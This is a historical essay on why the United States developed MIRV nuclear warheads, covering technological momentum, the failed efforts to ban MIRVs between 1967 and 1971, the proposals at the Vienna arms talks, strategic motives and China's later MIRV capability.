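The historian Thomas Hughes argued that money is only part of what makes a technology hard to stop. He developed the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 essay on the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, the firm BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressures. After the war it needed a use for its engineers, equipment and experience, so it turned to making methanol and then petrol from coal. By 1933 its successor, IG Farben, had put so much into petrol that it wanted a government that would guarantee a market, and it made a deal with the Nazis. In later work on electricity networks, Hughes argued that society can shape a technological system most easily while the system is young. As investment, trained people and supporting institutions accumulate, outsiders find it harder to redirect, though he did not think it ever became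 impossible.

Hughes's idea puts more weight on timing than York's did. It implies that the Pentagon could have rejected MIRV fairly easily in 1964 but only with difficulty in 1970. The worked example leads to the same conclusion when only money is counted.

Staff and suppliers did accumulate in the way Hughes described. When the Air Force closed the office for the WS-120A, a proposed giant missile, in March 1968, it moved most of the people to the Minuteman office, where they became the core of the Hard Rock Silo programme. In July 1969, while House members were hearing testimony on a proposed halt to MIRV testing, the Air Force hired Honeywell as a second maker of the Minuteman III guidance system. A year later it hired Thiokol as a second maker of the third stage. Buying from two firms is a normal precaution in case one fails or overcharges, but it also meant that two more groups of managers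 and workers would lose something if the missile programme stopped.

The Air Force kept improving Minuteman III after deploying it. It gave the missile better guidance, and later fitted 300 of the 550 missiles with a more powerful and more accurate warhead. People who already had a missile, a test range and a staff could always propose a better version, and each improvement cost far less than a new weapon.

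In 1964, though, Minuteman and the Navy's missile office had the momentum, while MIRV had no organisation of its own. Hughes's idea explains the steady demand for better missiles well, but it is much weaker at explaining why officials decided that a better missile should carry separately aimed warheads.

### Did anyone cite the money?

None of the main testimony or histories quotes an official who defended MIRV by pointing to what the government had already spent. In his 1969 testimony to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, Foster based his case on Soviet defences and the chance that the Soviet Union was close to deploying MIRVs of its own. When some people in Washington spoke of a "point of no return", they meant the point at which one side had tested MIRVs enough to trust them, so that the other would have to assume it was deploying them. Past spending is also missing from Potter's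 list of supporters' arguments and from the four basic reasons for a MIRV system in Buchonnet's history, though those four include saving money on silos and missiles.

This silence is weak evidence. An official who felt that stopping would waste the money already spent would have had good reason not to tell Congress, and might not have admitted it to himself. Someone may also have made this argument in a budget meeting that left no public record.

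But the sunk-cost fallacy kept MIRV going only if someone doubted that the weapon was worth its remaining cost and continued anyway to avoid wasting the money already spent. The known participants do not fit that description. Supporters thought MIRV was worth having, and the critics who disagreed wanted to stop. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the Nixon administration may even have speeded up deployment somewhat, although it had inherited the programme and could have blamed its predecessors for the money spent. It would have had little reason to hurry if it regretted the purchase.

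## Why did the attempts to ban MIRV fail?

Between 1967 and 1971, officials, scientists and members of Congress tried several times to arrange an agreement with Moscow that would keep MIRVs out of both arsenals. They faced a deadline because each government could check a ban fairly easily only until the other had finished testing the weapon, and the United States planned to test its MIRVs between August 1968 and June 1970.

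### What an outsider could check

Missile tests are hard to hide because a long-range missile crosses thousands of kilometres and comes down in a known area while the other side watches with radar, satellites and ships. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, quotes Greenwood's finding that observers on ships and aircraft near the point of impact had the best view and could easily detect a test with several warheads.

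Nobody could verify a MIRV ban by watching missiles already in their silos, because a crew could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the outside of the missile. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA science official, explained this problem to senators in April 1970, in hearings published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *ABM, MIRV, SALT and the nuclear arms race* (1970). An inspector would have to get inside the re-entry vehicle, or at least X-ray it from close up, and arrive at short notice so that nobody could switch the warheads first. Scoville thought Moscow would almost certainly refuse such inspections, and he doubted that Washington would accept them either.

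Supporters of a ban therefore concentrated on tests. If neither country could test a MIRV, neither would trust one enough to deploy it.

Sceptics replied that the Soviets might disguise their tests. Witnesses before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs suggested that the Soviets could release only one warhead from a MIRV bus, launch from deep inside the country, where American sensors had only a partial view, or hide a test in clouds of chaff. Potter thought releasing one warhead would probably fail as a disguise, because American sensors could detect the bus making the release, and the Soviets would learn little about the weapon from a test without the bus. A better objection was that a MIRV whose warheads land close together looks like an MRV, and most of the House witnesses accepted that a ban would have to cover MRV tests as well.

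Missile defence complicated efforts to ban MIRVs. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, explained why to his superiors at the State Department. If the Soviets had very few interceptors, the United States didn't need MIRVs to get its warheads through. But a defence covering the whole country would need large radars in many places, and once the Soviets had those, they might secretly upgrade their anti-aircraft missiles to stop warheads. American planners would then want MIRVs. A MIRV ban therefore made sense only alongside a tight limit on ABM systems, including the American one. Spiers warned that the government might have to choose between a MIRV ban and a defence against Chinese missiles.

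### The tests of August 1968

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that State Department experts proposed in January 1967 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded on-site inspection. The argument lasted until June 1968, when Kosygin wrote to Johnson that he was ready to discuss strategic arms in more concrete terms. By then the first full MIRV tests were weeks away.

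That summer an assistant secretary of defense recommended postponing full MIRV tests until the end of the year, in the Department of Defense's *MIRV Testing*, a memorandum to Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford. He defined a full test as one in which the bus left its original path and released more than one re-entry vehicle, or left that path more than once. The engineers could carry on with everything else. The Air Force and the Navy both said they could still bring their missiles into service on time. The delay would cost the Air Force $5 million to $10 million and the Navy nothing, on a programme that would cost at least $10 billion.

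He argued that waiting would leave the government free to accept a test ban, because after testing "there would be no way to ban them" without very intrusive inspection. Testing on the eve of talks might also prompt Soviet propaganda and look bad abroad. The Pentagon's research office agreed that the schedule would hold but still objected, saying that the United States could negotiate from a stronger position once it had tested.

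The services went ahead, and the first MIRV flew on 16 August. The Joint Chiefs approved the government's position for the talks only after that flight, and the position left out MIRVs. Days later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson lost his chance to open negotiations.

Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the talks, believes that Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABM systems. The delegation's instructions give this view some support, since they did not explicitly permit MIRVs and required the delegation to refer any Soviet proposal to stop testing them to Washington. But Johnson and Rusk had kept quiet about a ban because they expected the military to resist it. To propose one, they would have had to overrule the Joint Chiefs during the talks, a few months before leaving office,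 and Clifford opposed the idea too.

A postponement would also have done less than it seems, because it would have expired in December 1968 and the talks did not open until November 1969. Richard Nixon would have had to extend it. Days before the first flights, George Wilson of The Washington Post reported that MIRV still needed about two years of testing, so the next president could scrap it. His report survives with *Memorandum for the Record from L. K. White* (1968), a CIA document.

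### Congress asks for a freeze

Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Nixon in April 1969, urging him to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately stop testing MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president in May that a moratorium would limit his options. In June, 45 members of Congress publicly warned of the consequences of the United States completing its tests.

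In the House, 113 members backed resolutions calling for a mutual freeze on testing and deployment during the talks. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs heard 15 witnesses on the resolutions in July and August 1969. It found no firm evidence that either side had yet tested enough to trust its MIRVs, which left a little time for a ban. By June the Air Force had flown seven of 28 planned MIRV tests on Minuteman, with the rest due over the next year.

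The subcommittee also thought the United States could reassure the Soviets even after its own development tests ended. Soviet officials could read the American press and follow Congress, and they would notice if the usual tests of newly deployed missiles never took place. Americans had no similar way to follow Soviet plans.

Its members concluded that MIRVs might tempt a country to strike first, and they urged the government to give a freeze high priority. But they advised the House not to pass a resolution yet, because they wanted a firm agreement with extra rules about how each side launched its missiles, and they thought that only negotiators could work those out. This was reasonable advice if the negotiators wanted a ban, but the members were relying on the administration to raise the subject, and it had not agreed to do so.

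Brooke got much further in the Senate. In April 1970, as the main round of talks was about to open in Vienna, senators voted 72 to 6 for his resolution asking for an immediate suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind Nixon, and the same Congress kept funding the missiles. It also asked for less than Brooke had wanted a year earlier, because it dealt with deployment and the American tests were by then nearly complete.

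### "Stop where we are"

Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and was to lead the American delegation, made the most complete case for a ban from inside the government. In May 1969 he proposed that neither country add ICBM launchers or deploy mobile ones, and that both give up MIRVs and ABM systems. According to Kieninger, Smith reasoned that each side already had enough missiles to survive an attack and retaliate. If the Soviets also built no more missile defences, the United States would lose its main public reason for MIRVs.

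A calculation by his agency supported him. By 1978 the Soviets might fit eight warheads to each of 400 SS-9 missiles, which would give them 3,200 accurate warheads to aim at 1,000 Minutemen. That was far more than the few hundred interceptors of the planned Safeguard system could stop. American MIRVs would come first, but Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more, so the United States had more to lose if both sides went ahead. Spiers made a similar forecast the following March. He estimated that the SS-9 could carry seven times Minuteman's payload and that the Soviets could have 3,300 warheads able to destroy hard targets by the end of the 1970s.

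This persuaded two members of Kissinger's own staff to support Smith's proposal, and in June 1969 even Laird accepted that a MIRV ban was in the American interest. By September he had changed his mind, saying that the United States could not monitor Soviet work on missile defence well enough.

The Joint Chiefs opposed a moratorium throughout. Wheeler told Laird in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protection of a treaty, and that it would prejudge the negotiations. He conceded that American sensors could detect full-range MIRV tests if the Soviets kept testing as they had so far, but he was less confident about detecting tests done by other methods.

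Nixon told Smith to take the subject in smaller bites and never let him present the proposal. In October he told Kissinger that MIRV was the one issue on which he really wanted to hold the line. When preliminary talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, Smith had no authority even to ask what the Soviets thought about MIRVs. Neither side mentioned them before the talks ended in December, when the American test programme was about six months from completion. Smith suspected the Soviets were waiting for Congress and the public to force the Americans to raise the subject.

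### The argument over the SS-9

A test ban would have been pointless if the Soviets already had a MIRV, so the case for a ban depended heavily on what they were testing. On 21 April 1969 Laird reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* (1969) that they had flown another SS-9 with three re-entry vehicles. Many intelligence analysts thought this was an MRV, but the Pentagon argued that it did the same job as a MIRV, because the three warheads might land in a pattern that matched the spacing of Minuteman silos.

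Foster used the uncertainty in the House hearings, saying he saw no way to be sure that the Soviet weapon was not ready to deploy. But he also said he knew of nobody in the intelligence agencies who thought the Soviets had finished testing it. The second statement matters more for a ban, because a government is unlikely to replace proven missiles with ones it is still testing.

The CIA also came under pressure. In 1976 Frank Church's Senate intelligence committee reported that Richard Helms, the agency's director, had cut a paragraph from the 1969 estimate of Soviet forces after one of Laird's assistants told him that it contradicted the Secretary's public position. The paragraph described a Soviet attempt to acquire the means for a first strike as highly unlikely. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a footnote. This dispute over Soviet intentions was separate from the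 technical question of the three warheads, but the case for American MIRVs and Safeguard drew on both.

In March 1970 Spiers still thought Soviet testing had not gone too far for a ban, though he noted that the Pentagon disagreed. The Soviets never put MIRVs on the SS-9, which supports his view.

### The proposals at Vienna

When the main talks opened in Vienna in April 1970, both governments proposed to ban MIRVs. They proposed to ban different things:

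| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production and storage | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each proposal suited the country that made it. Spiers had written a month earlier that the United States could already stop testing and still deploy MIRVs it trusted to get through Soviet defences. The American plan would have let it keep making MIRVs and storing them. If the agreement had collapsed, the Air Force could have started putting them on missiles straight away, while Soviet engineers, barred from testing, would have been years behind.

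The Soviet plan would have let Soviet engineers keep testing MIRVs until they caught up, while the United States would have had to stop making a weapon that was almost ready. Americans also had no way to see inside Soviet factories, so they would have had to trust Moscow not to build MIRVs.

The American and Soviet proposals overlapped only on deployment, which neither country could check from outside. An agreement to ban only deployment would have been close to useless without inspections, which the Soviets refused. A useful ban also had to cover tests, and it had to cover production to be fair to the side that had not tested.

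Kieninger thinks the American offer was meant to fail. Three of the four options prepared for Nixon that spring permitted MIRVs, including the Pentagon's, which Nixon told his delegation he favoured. In this account, the White House offered a ban to satisfy Congress, but required on-site inspection and left out production to make sure that Moscow would refuse. The evidence on inspection is fairly strong, because Kissinger's science advisers believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban without it. But the Joint Chiefs had been demanding inspection since 1967, and some of them presumably meant it. The White House may also have left out production because nobody could monitor it. The evidence about Nixon's intentions is stronger, because he had told Kissinger in private what he wanted.

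The Soviet proposal was not generous either, and it is unclear whether Moscow would have accepted a test ban. Soviet negotiators had implied that they opposed one. They had good reason to, since a ban would have frozen an American lead.

### The McCloy committee

In March 1970 the outside panel that advised Nixon on arms control recommended a ban on MIRVs backed by a flight-test ban and few or no ABM interceptors. Its chairman was John McCloy, a banker and former senior official, and its members included Rusk, Harold Brown and Lauris Norstad, a former commander of NATO forces. In June the panel told Nixon that on-site inspection would add very little to American confidence in such a ban.

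The American delegation dropped MIRVs from its proposals at the end of the Vienna round. In November the Soviets repeated their offer of a ban on production and deployment. McCloy wrote to Nixon again on 1 December, pointing out that the United States had still never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection, and that the Soviets had therefore never refused one. He suggested that the Americans suspend MIRV deployment and the Soviets suspend flight tests for a fixed period while they negotiated. Each could start again quickly if the other did.

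The committee worried most that Soviet MIRVs would put Minuteman at risk, since replacing or protecting it would cost tens of billions of dollars. It also thought that the United States had little need for MIRVs if the Soviets defended only Moscow, and that the money would be better spent on conventional forces. By then the SS-9 tests had begun to look like the start of a real MIRV programme, though the evidence was not conclusive. McCloy argued that it was better to freeze the Soviet programme at a primitive stage than to wait for certainty.

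Kissinger (1970) replied on Christmas Eve. He doubted that the Soviets were serious, because their delegates had been "extremely coy" when Americans asked about the offer. He also said that their programme had progressed and that they might already have begun deployment, which in fact began about four years later. His doubts about Soviet seriousness were better founded, but the United States would have given up little by testing them with a standstill. It had at most about a hundred MIRVed missiles in service or on the way, and it would have kept the ability to resume.

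Smith made one more attempt after the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, sounded him out in July 1971 about a complete ban on ABM systems. Such a ban would have removed the usual argument for MIRVs, but Nixon refused to let Smith pursue it.

### Was it ever too late?

Most people on both sides of the argument came to believe that the chance to ban MIRV had passed once the United States finished testing. Potter called this a myth in 1977. He argued that a ban on flight tests could still work even after both countries had deployed hundreds of MIRVed missiles, though he didn't deny that the earlier opportunity was real.

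Air forces keep testing missiles after deploying them, to check that they still work as their parts age. By October 1975 the Air Force had launched 38 Minuteman IIIs in its operational test programme, and it planned to launch seven more each year. It told senators that cutting its tests of all ICBMs from an average of 43 a year to between five and ten would seriously reduce its confidence in the missiles' reliability and accuracy. Potter argued that if both countries stopped testing land-based MIRVs altogether, commanders would gradually lose faith in them and press for single-warhead missiles that they could test. As before, each side could check the ban by watching for flights.

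He would have let both navies keep their MIRVs, because missiles on submarines do not invite attack and because the exemption would have reduced opposition from the armed services.

The proposal is ingenious, but confidence might decay slowly. Potter acknowledged that a government that wanted MIRVs only to use against cities might be in no hurry to replace untested ones. The Air Force had hinted at another possibility, deploying more MIRVs to make up for the less reliable ones.

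Still, Potter's argument weakens the claim that verification made a ban impossible. In one respect, a test ban may even have been easier to agree on in 1977 than in 1970, because both sides had tested MIRVs by then and neither would have been left without the technology. Potter thought the main obstacle was bureaucratic resistance, because officials who had an operational weapon would not want to give it up, whatever they thought about monitoring.

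### Could Nixon have forced a ban through?

William Hyland, who served on Kissinger's staff, believed that Nixon could not have imposed a ban on the Pentagon. The Joint Chiefs had opposed every version of a ban since 1967, and Johnson had avoided the subject because he feared them. Nixon also needed his allies in Congress. In August 1969 the Senate tied on whether to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. If Nixon had asked the military to give up both MIRVs and Safeguard, generals might have testified against his treaty.

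But Nixon never asked, so nobody knows how hard they would have fought. He could have cited the Senate's 72 to 6 vote, and for a few months in 1969 his Secretary of Defense accepted that a ban was desirable. In 1972 he signed a treaty that cut Safeguard from a planned twelve sites to two, and he got the Joint Chiefs to accept the cut. Hyland's judgement is plausible for a treaty that banned MIRVs permanently, but much less convincing for a pause in testing, which the president could have ordered without the Senate.

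In the summer of 1968, the United States could have held back with little disruption. Nobody had flown a MIRV, the services could have kept their schedules, and Clifford already had an order ready to sign. Refusing MIRV in 1964 would have caused even less disruption, but there was almost nobody to argue for it. Potter cites Greenwood as observing that as late as 1965 nearly everyone who knew about MIRV thought it was good for arms control, and few arms control experts knew about it because the programme was secret. Clifford or Johnson could have ordered the delay, but only Nixon was in office long enough to turn it into a ban.

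Nixon's best opportunity came in the first half of 1969. Stopping then would have been a bigger sacrifice for him than for Johnson, because it would probably have delayed Minuteman III's entry into service. But the United States would have been giving up a weapon it had only partly tested, and could have asked the Soviets to do the same. After the summer of 1970 it had nothing similar to offer. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that Moscow stop testing MIRVs on its land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs, and Brezhnev flatly refused. That August Kissinger told Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward."

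## Did American leaders want MIRV for strategic reasons?

Nixon told Kissinger that MIRV was the one issue on which he wanted to hold the line, presumably because he expected to gain something by keeping it. Some scholars think the United States built so many MIRVs mainly because its leaders saw a strategic advantage in them. In their view, these leaders understood fairly well what the weapon would do and wanted it anyway, because they believed that a country that fell behind in nuclear arms would lose influence over its enemy and the trust of its allies.

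### Green and Long's argument

Green and Long, in the volume edited by Krepon and colleagues, set out to explain why the United States sought "hard-target kill", the ability to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. This takes accuracy and yield as well as many warheads, so MIRV is only part of their subject. They think domestic politics hindered the effort more often than it helped. The usual explanations treat domestic politics as the cause. They hold that armed services like offensive weapons because these bring them money and independence, and that hawkish politicians win votes and allies in industry by supporting them.

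They repeat the evidence that much of the Air Force was unenthusiastic about MIRV and add evidence from the 1970s. In 1976 the Air Force campaigned hardest for its B-1 bomber, even though it might have been expected to favour the MX, a new ICBM with ten warheads and about twice the accuracy of an improved Minuteman III. Doves in Congress made a deal with Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator and Air Force reservist, to support the B-1 in exchange for his support for a ban on putting the MX in silos. The MX did not enter service until 1986.

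The Navy's missile office was reluctant too. When Pentagon civilians wanted a more accurate successor to Poseidon, they disguised the demand as one about range, requiring the new missile to be as accurate at 4,000 nautical miles as Poseidon was at 2,000. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that congressional critics planned a sharp attack on counterforce in 1974, and quoted Senator Harold Hughes's fear that it might be "the opening gun in a new arms race".

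The steadiest demand came from presidents and their senior advisers, and Green and Long use the minutes of their meetings to show that one motive was appearances. In March 1973 Nixon told the National Security Council that Soviet leaders would look at the risk of nuclear attack and would not care much about the differences between the two arsenals. "But to our Allies and the public, appearances matter," he said. Schlesinger told Kissinger in 1974 that a Soviet attack on American missiles was "not reasonable", yet he still wanted bigger warheads. "Simple people look at the difference in numbers and see us behind," he explained. These remarks are good evidence of the motive because the speakers were admitting in private that the military case was weak.

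The other main motive was damage limitation, which officials seldom discussed openly because destroying the enemy's missiles works best for the side that fires first. In February 1969 Nixon agreed with General Wheeler that a first-strike capability, even a destabilising one, would be worth having if the country could build and afford it. In 1974 the Pentagon told its war planners that an all-out American first strike should put at least one warhead on every Soviet missile site and bomber base, even where the chance of destroying it was low, which would take many warheads.

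Green and Long give less weight to two reasons that officials often gave in public. One was that new weapons would give Moscow a reason to negotiate, but in the end neither side traded its weapons away. The other was the "limited nuclear option", a small strike meant to show resolve and persuade the enemy to stop. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, Schlesinger argued in his March 1974 annual report that a president needed choices "other than suicide or surrender". But a small strike does not have to destroy silos, and the government study behind the policy had concluded that existing weapons could already do much of the job.

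Green and Long's claim that domestic politics mostly restrained weapons programs is harder to accept in full. In 1976 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld admitted to colleagues that he had left a more powerful Minuteman warhead out of the budget because it was an election year, then proposed going along with a congressional committee that wanted it. Under President Carter, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance dropped his opposition to the MX missile because he thought the Senate would not approve a new arms treaty without it. The Joint Chiefs endorsed that treaty only a week after the government announced that it would buy the missile. Green and Long report these cases but treat them as secondary, and a reader could fairly give them more weight.

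### Too late for 1964

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Nixon, Ford and Carter years, but the Pentagon chose MIRV in 1964. Nixon, Kissinger and Schlesinger had no part in that choice, though Harold Brown and Paul Nitze worked on both the early programme and the later policy. In October 1970 Nitze, by then an arms negotiator, listed "an effective first-strike capability of our own" among the answers to Soviet threats against Minuteman. He said that an accuracy of a tenth of a mile looked feasible and would give a Minuteman III warhead a 90 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. (Hafemeister's formula gives 96 per cent for a 300 psi silo.) This shows what Nitze hoped for once the missile existed, but it is weaker evidence of why he had supported MIRV six years earlier.

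There is less evidence of strategic motives from the 1960s. McNamara did mention in an annual statement that Poseidon could attack hardened targets. But his 1967 Life interview, which Krepon quotes, strongly supports York's argument. In it he listed MIRV's low cost and its ability to beat defences, then added that, "more important", the United States was "capitalizing on a major new technological advance".

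Green and Long's explanation fits the improvements of the 1970s much better than it fits the original decision. The new guidance system doubled the accuracy of Minuteman III, and the new warheads on 300 of the missiles had a yield of 330 kilotons. If the first version had a CEP of a quarter of a mile, Hafemeister's formula gives the following chances that one warhead destroys one silo:

| Minuteman III warhead | 300 psi silo | 2,500 psi silo |
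|---|---|---|
| 170 kilotons, CEP 0.25 mile | 39% | 11% |
| 330 kilotons, CEP 0.125 mile | 95% | 53% |

The improvements made Minuteman III a good weapon against silos. Officials who only wanted to reach Soviet cities would have had no reason to pay for them. It therefore seems that the civilians of the 1970s wanted to attack silos and found that they could build on MIRV, which already existed.

### Soviet missiles and American warheads

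Krepon's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) asks why the Nixon administration let MIRVs go ahead when it knew that Moscow would follow, and reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. Krepon accepts that Nixon feared the Pentagon and its allies in Congress. But Nixon offended the same people by opening relations with China and giving up a nationwide missile defence, so that fear cannot have been decisive. Difficulty with verification was not decisive either, because a ban on flight tests was feasible without inspectors. Krepon thinks technology explains when MIRVs appeared but not why each superpower ended up with more than 10,000 warheads. This leaves two main causes, the Soviet challenge and the American commitment to counterforce targeting.

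This argument is convincing about the scale of the build-up, which is mostly what Krepon wants to explain. It is less convincing about why the United States built any MIRVs at all, because a cause too weak to produce 10,000 warheads could still produce the first few hundred.

By "the Soviet challenge" Krepon mostly means Soviet missiles, whereas the usual account of MIRV stresses Soviet interceptors. During the first arms talks, the Soviet Union was building 200 to 300 new long-range missiles a year, and the United States had stopped adding launchers. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that MIRVs were "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". Laird defended them in similar terms in a 1985 essay that Arms Control Wonk quotes at length. He wrote that MIRVs were a fairly cheap way to modernise the force, would leave the United States with more warheads after a Soviet first strike, and were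 a hedge against Soviet ABMs. He thought no other response was feasible because many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending.

Laird's defence has weak points. In 1969 he told a senator that he could not call MIRV a response to the Soviet ABM system, yet in 1985 he listed that system among the reasons. His point about surviving warheads is strong for submarines but weak for silos. He is more convincing about money, since MIRV was the obvious alternative if Congress would not pay for hundreds of new silos. That complicates Green and Long's account, because here domestic resistance to spending made MIRV more attractive.

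Kieninger thinks Nixon also wanted to regain some of the superiority that the United States had lost. Nixon recalled in 1972 that the Cuban missile crisis had been "no contest" because the United States had a ten to one advantage. He could not restore that advantage by building more missiles, since the public was tired of the costs of the Cold War and Vietnam, but he could hope for a lead in quality. In August 1971 he told Laird and the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

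The Interim Agreement of May 1972, which froze the number of launchers for five years, made this trade explicit. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBMs and 740 submarine missiles, and the United States 1,054 and 656. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, had to explain the difference to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. He wrote that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, while the Soviet Union had 3,700. Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. The trade was almost certainly deliberate, although American leaders were choosing to keep and use a lead that others had created.

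### The ABM Treaty as a test

On the same occasion in May 1972, the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country only two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one beside a missile field. If the United States had wanted MIRVs to get through Soviet defences, it should now have lost most of its interest in them. A witness had told a Senate committee in 1971, in a statement printed in the Congressional Record, that if the talks succeeded in limiting ABMs, the country would "never have needed the Poseidon system" and could have saved about $4 billion. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that MIRVs had started as a hedge against ABM, and that they might become less valuable if both sides also avoided counterforce.

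But the Air Force went on to install all of its planned Minuteman IIIs, most of which were not yet in place, and the Navy kept putting Poseidon on its submarines. The Pentagon also began making its warheads more accurate, which does not help them get past interceptors. FAS, an association of scientists concerned with arms control, noted in February 1974 that Schlesinger had started this work months before he announced it.

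Schlesinger's statement to the Senate on 4 March 1974 is therefore puzzling. In the exchange with Senator Stuart Symington that Krepon quotes, Schlesinger said the United States would not deploy MIRVs without Soviet ABMs, and described MIRV research as a precaution in case Moscow broke the treaty. Yet hundreds of MIRVed missiles were already in service. The date is plausible, since the Congressional Record lists a closed subcommittee session with Schlesinger for that day. His answer would make more sense if the two men had been discussing MaRVs, warheads that can manoeuvre on the way down to dodge interceptors, though this is only a guess. The Pentagon was still researching MaRVs in 1974, and the two names differ by one letter.

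If MIRV was meant to overcome Soviet defences, the risk that the ABM Treaty would collapse, or that the Soviets would secretly upgrade their anti-aircraft missiles to intercept warheads, was a reason to keep some MIRVs in service and stay able to build more. But it was a poor reason to fill every planned silo on schedule, because interceptors for a whole country would take years to build and Americans would see the work.

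The technological, bureaucratic and contractor explanations all easily pass the test. The 1971 witness thought the United States had gone ahead "because technology was available", and engineers, admirals and missile manufacturers would have had no reason to stop in 1972. But these explanations would have passed it under almost any treaty that did not limit MIRVs, so the test does little to support one of them over another.

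What officials did before the treaty gives the strategic explanation a little more support. In July 1970 Laird's deputy, David Packard, wrote to Kissinger that if the Soviets kept a defence around Moscow it would be "easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress". Kissinger's own science advisers favoured banning ABMs altogether. According to Kieninger, the White House and the Pentagon resisted a total ban partly because it might have endangered MIRV. So at least some officials valued the Moscow interceptors as an argument for a weapon they wanted for other reasons.

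The test has a serious flaw, though. The Interim Agreement, signed with the treaty, left the Soviet Union with about 640 more launchers than the United States. The package therefore reduced the need to get past Soviet defences but strengthened the case for using MIRV to offset the Soviet lead in launchers, and nobody can tell what Washington would have done if it had limited ABMs and agreed to equal numbers of missiles. The test does show that after 1972 the need to get past Soviet defences was not keeping the programme going on its own. It is much weaker evidence about 1964, when American planners expected far larger Soviet defences than ever appeared.

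### Kissinger's regret

In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on the outline of a second treaty, which would let each side put MIRVs on up to 1,320 launchers. Kissinger told reporters afterwards that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970".

Krepon does not believe Kissinger. He writes that Kissinger and every other important participant "knew full well" what would follow: many more warheads, fears for land-based missiles and a faster arms race. The documents mostly support Krepon. In June 1969 Kissinger's own staff sent him a memorandum with the forecast that Soviet missiles could one day aim 3,200 warheads at Minuteman. That month he also spoke of a "massive problem" after the CIA found the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. According to Kieninger, Kissinger's worry was that the news would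 make a ban harder to prevent.

Although officials had been warned about MIRV, some seem to have given it little thought. In 1971 senators asked Packard to compare a world with MIRVs and one without, and he said he did not see that it would make "any significant difference". When the delegation to the arms talks met Nixon in April 1970 to discuss its options, he grew bored and left the choice to Kissinger. The claim that American leaders knowingly chose MIRV fits Kissinger better than it fits Nixon.

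By 1973 Kissinger was privately worried about MIRVs. He told Alexis Johnson, who led the American delegation, that equal numbers of equally good MIRVs would produce "a first strike world again". In April he wrote to Nixon that unlimited MIRVs would greatly help the Soviet Union and might eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. So the regret he expressed in 1974 was probably sincere, though others had described the danger to him five years earlier.

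Kieninger calls the policy self-defeating. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a technical lead and a stable relationship with Moscow, and in his view they had lost the lead by 1974 and damaged the relationship. By the time the Soviets were putting MIRVs on bigger missiles and adding about 500 warheads a year, the Americans had little left to offer in exchange for Soviet restraint. Some American forecasts put the Soviet total at 14,000 warheads on ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s, but it never came close.

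Kieninger attributes this to a miscalculation of how fast Soviet engineers would move. That is doubtful, because Kissinger told McCloy in December 1970 that the Soviets might already be deploying MIRVs. He also promised senators only that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the Interim Agreement, and on Kieninger's figures it should have. Three years at 500 warheads a year would have taken the Soviets from 3,700 to about 5,200, still short of the American 5,900. The mistake was to think that a lead of about five years was worth an arms race that would outlast it.

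Kissinger did not always talk as though the policy had failed. In April 1974 he told Schlesinger that only the United States could gain from a first strike, because most of the Soviet force was on land. Days after Vladivostok he made the same case to Chinese leaders. He said that both countries' land-based missiles, which made up 85 per cent of the Soviet force but only 35 per cent of the American one, would be vulnerable by the early 1980s. He had reason to sound confident with the Chinese, whom he wanted on the American side, but not with Schlesinger. He apparently thought the United States still had an advantage in the worst case, if that was the policy's aim.

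The Vladivostok ceiling required neither side to give up much. The United States had planned 1,046 Minuteman III and Poseidon launchers, so it could have deployed them all and added 274 more.

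## Have governments ever held back from MIRVs or given them up?

Governments have sometimes held back from MIRVs or removed them, so technological momentum does not always prevail. China went without MIRVs for years after its engineers had most of the parts. The United States took two of the three warheads off every Minuteman III. It also shut down its Safeguard missile defence in 1976, soon after finishing it. India's leaders moved slowly, though they did eventually test a MIRV.

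### China's long wait

On 3 September 2015 China paraded a large missile, the DF-5B, through Beijing, and the official announcers said it carried several nuclear warheads. Until shortly before then, American intelligence had judged that every Chinese missile carried only one. Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote the China chapter in the volume edited by Krepon and colleagues, thinks China could have put several warheads on the DF-5 nearly two decades earlier.

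China developed some of the technology for MIRVs even earlier. In 1981 it put three satellites into orbit with one rocket. According to *What if China Develops MIRVs?* (Zhao and Logan, 2015), it could place several satellites in different orbits from a single rocket by 1990. Later in the 1990s, Chinese engineers built a satellite dispenser that American intelligence thought could become a MIRV bus. Between 1992 and 1996, China tested a warhead with a yield of perhaps 500 kilotons, light enough for a DF-5 missile to carry three or four.

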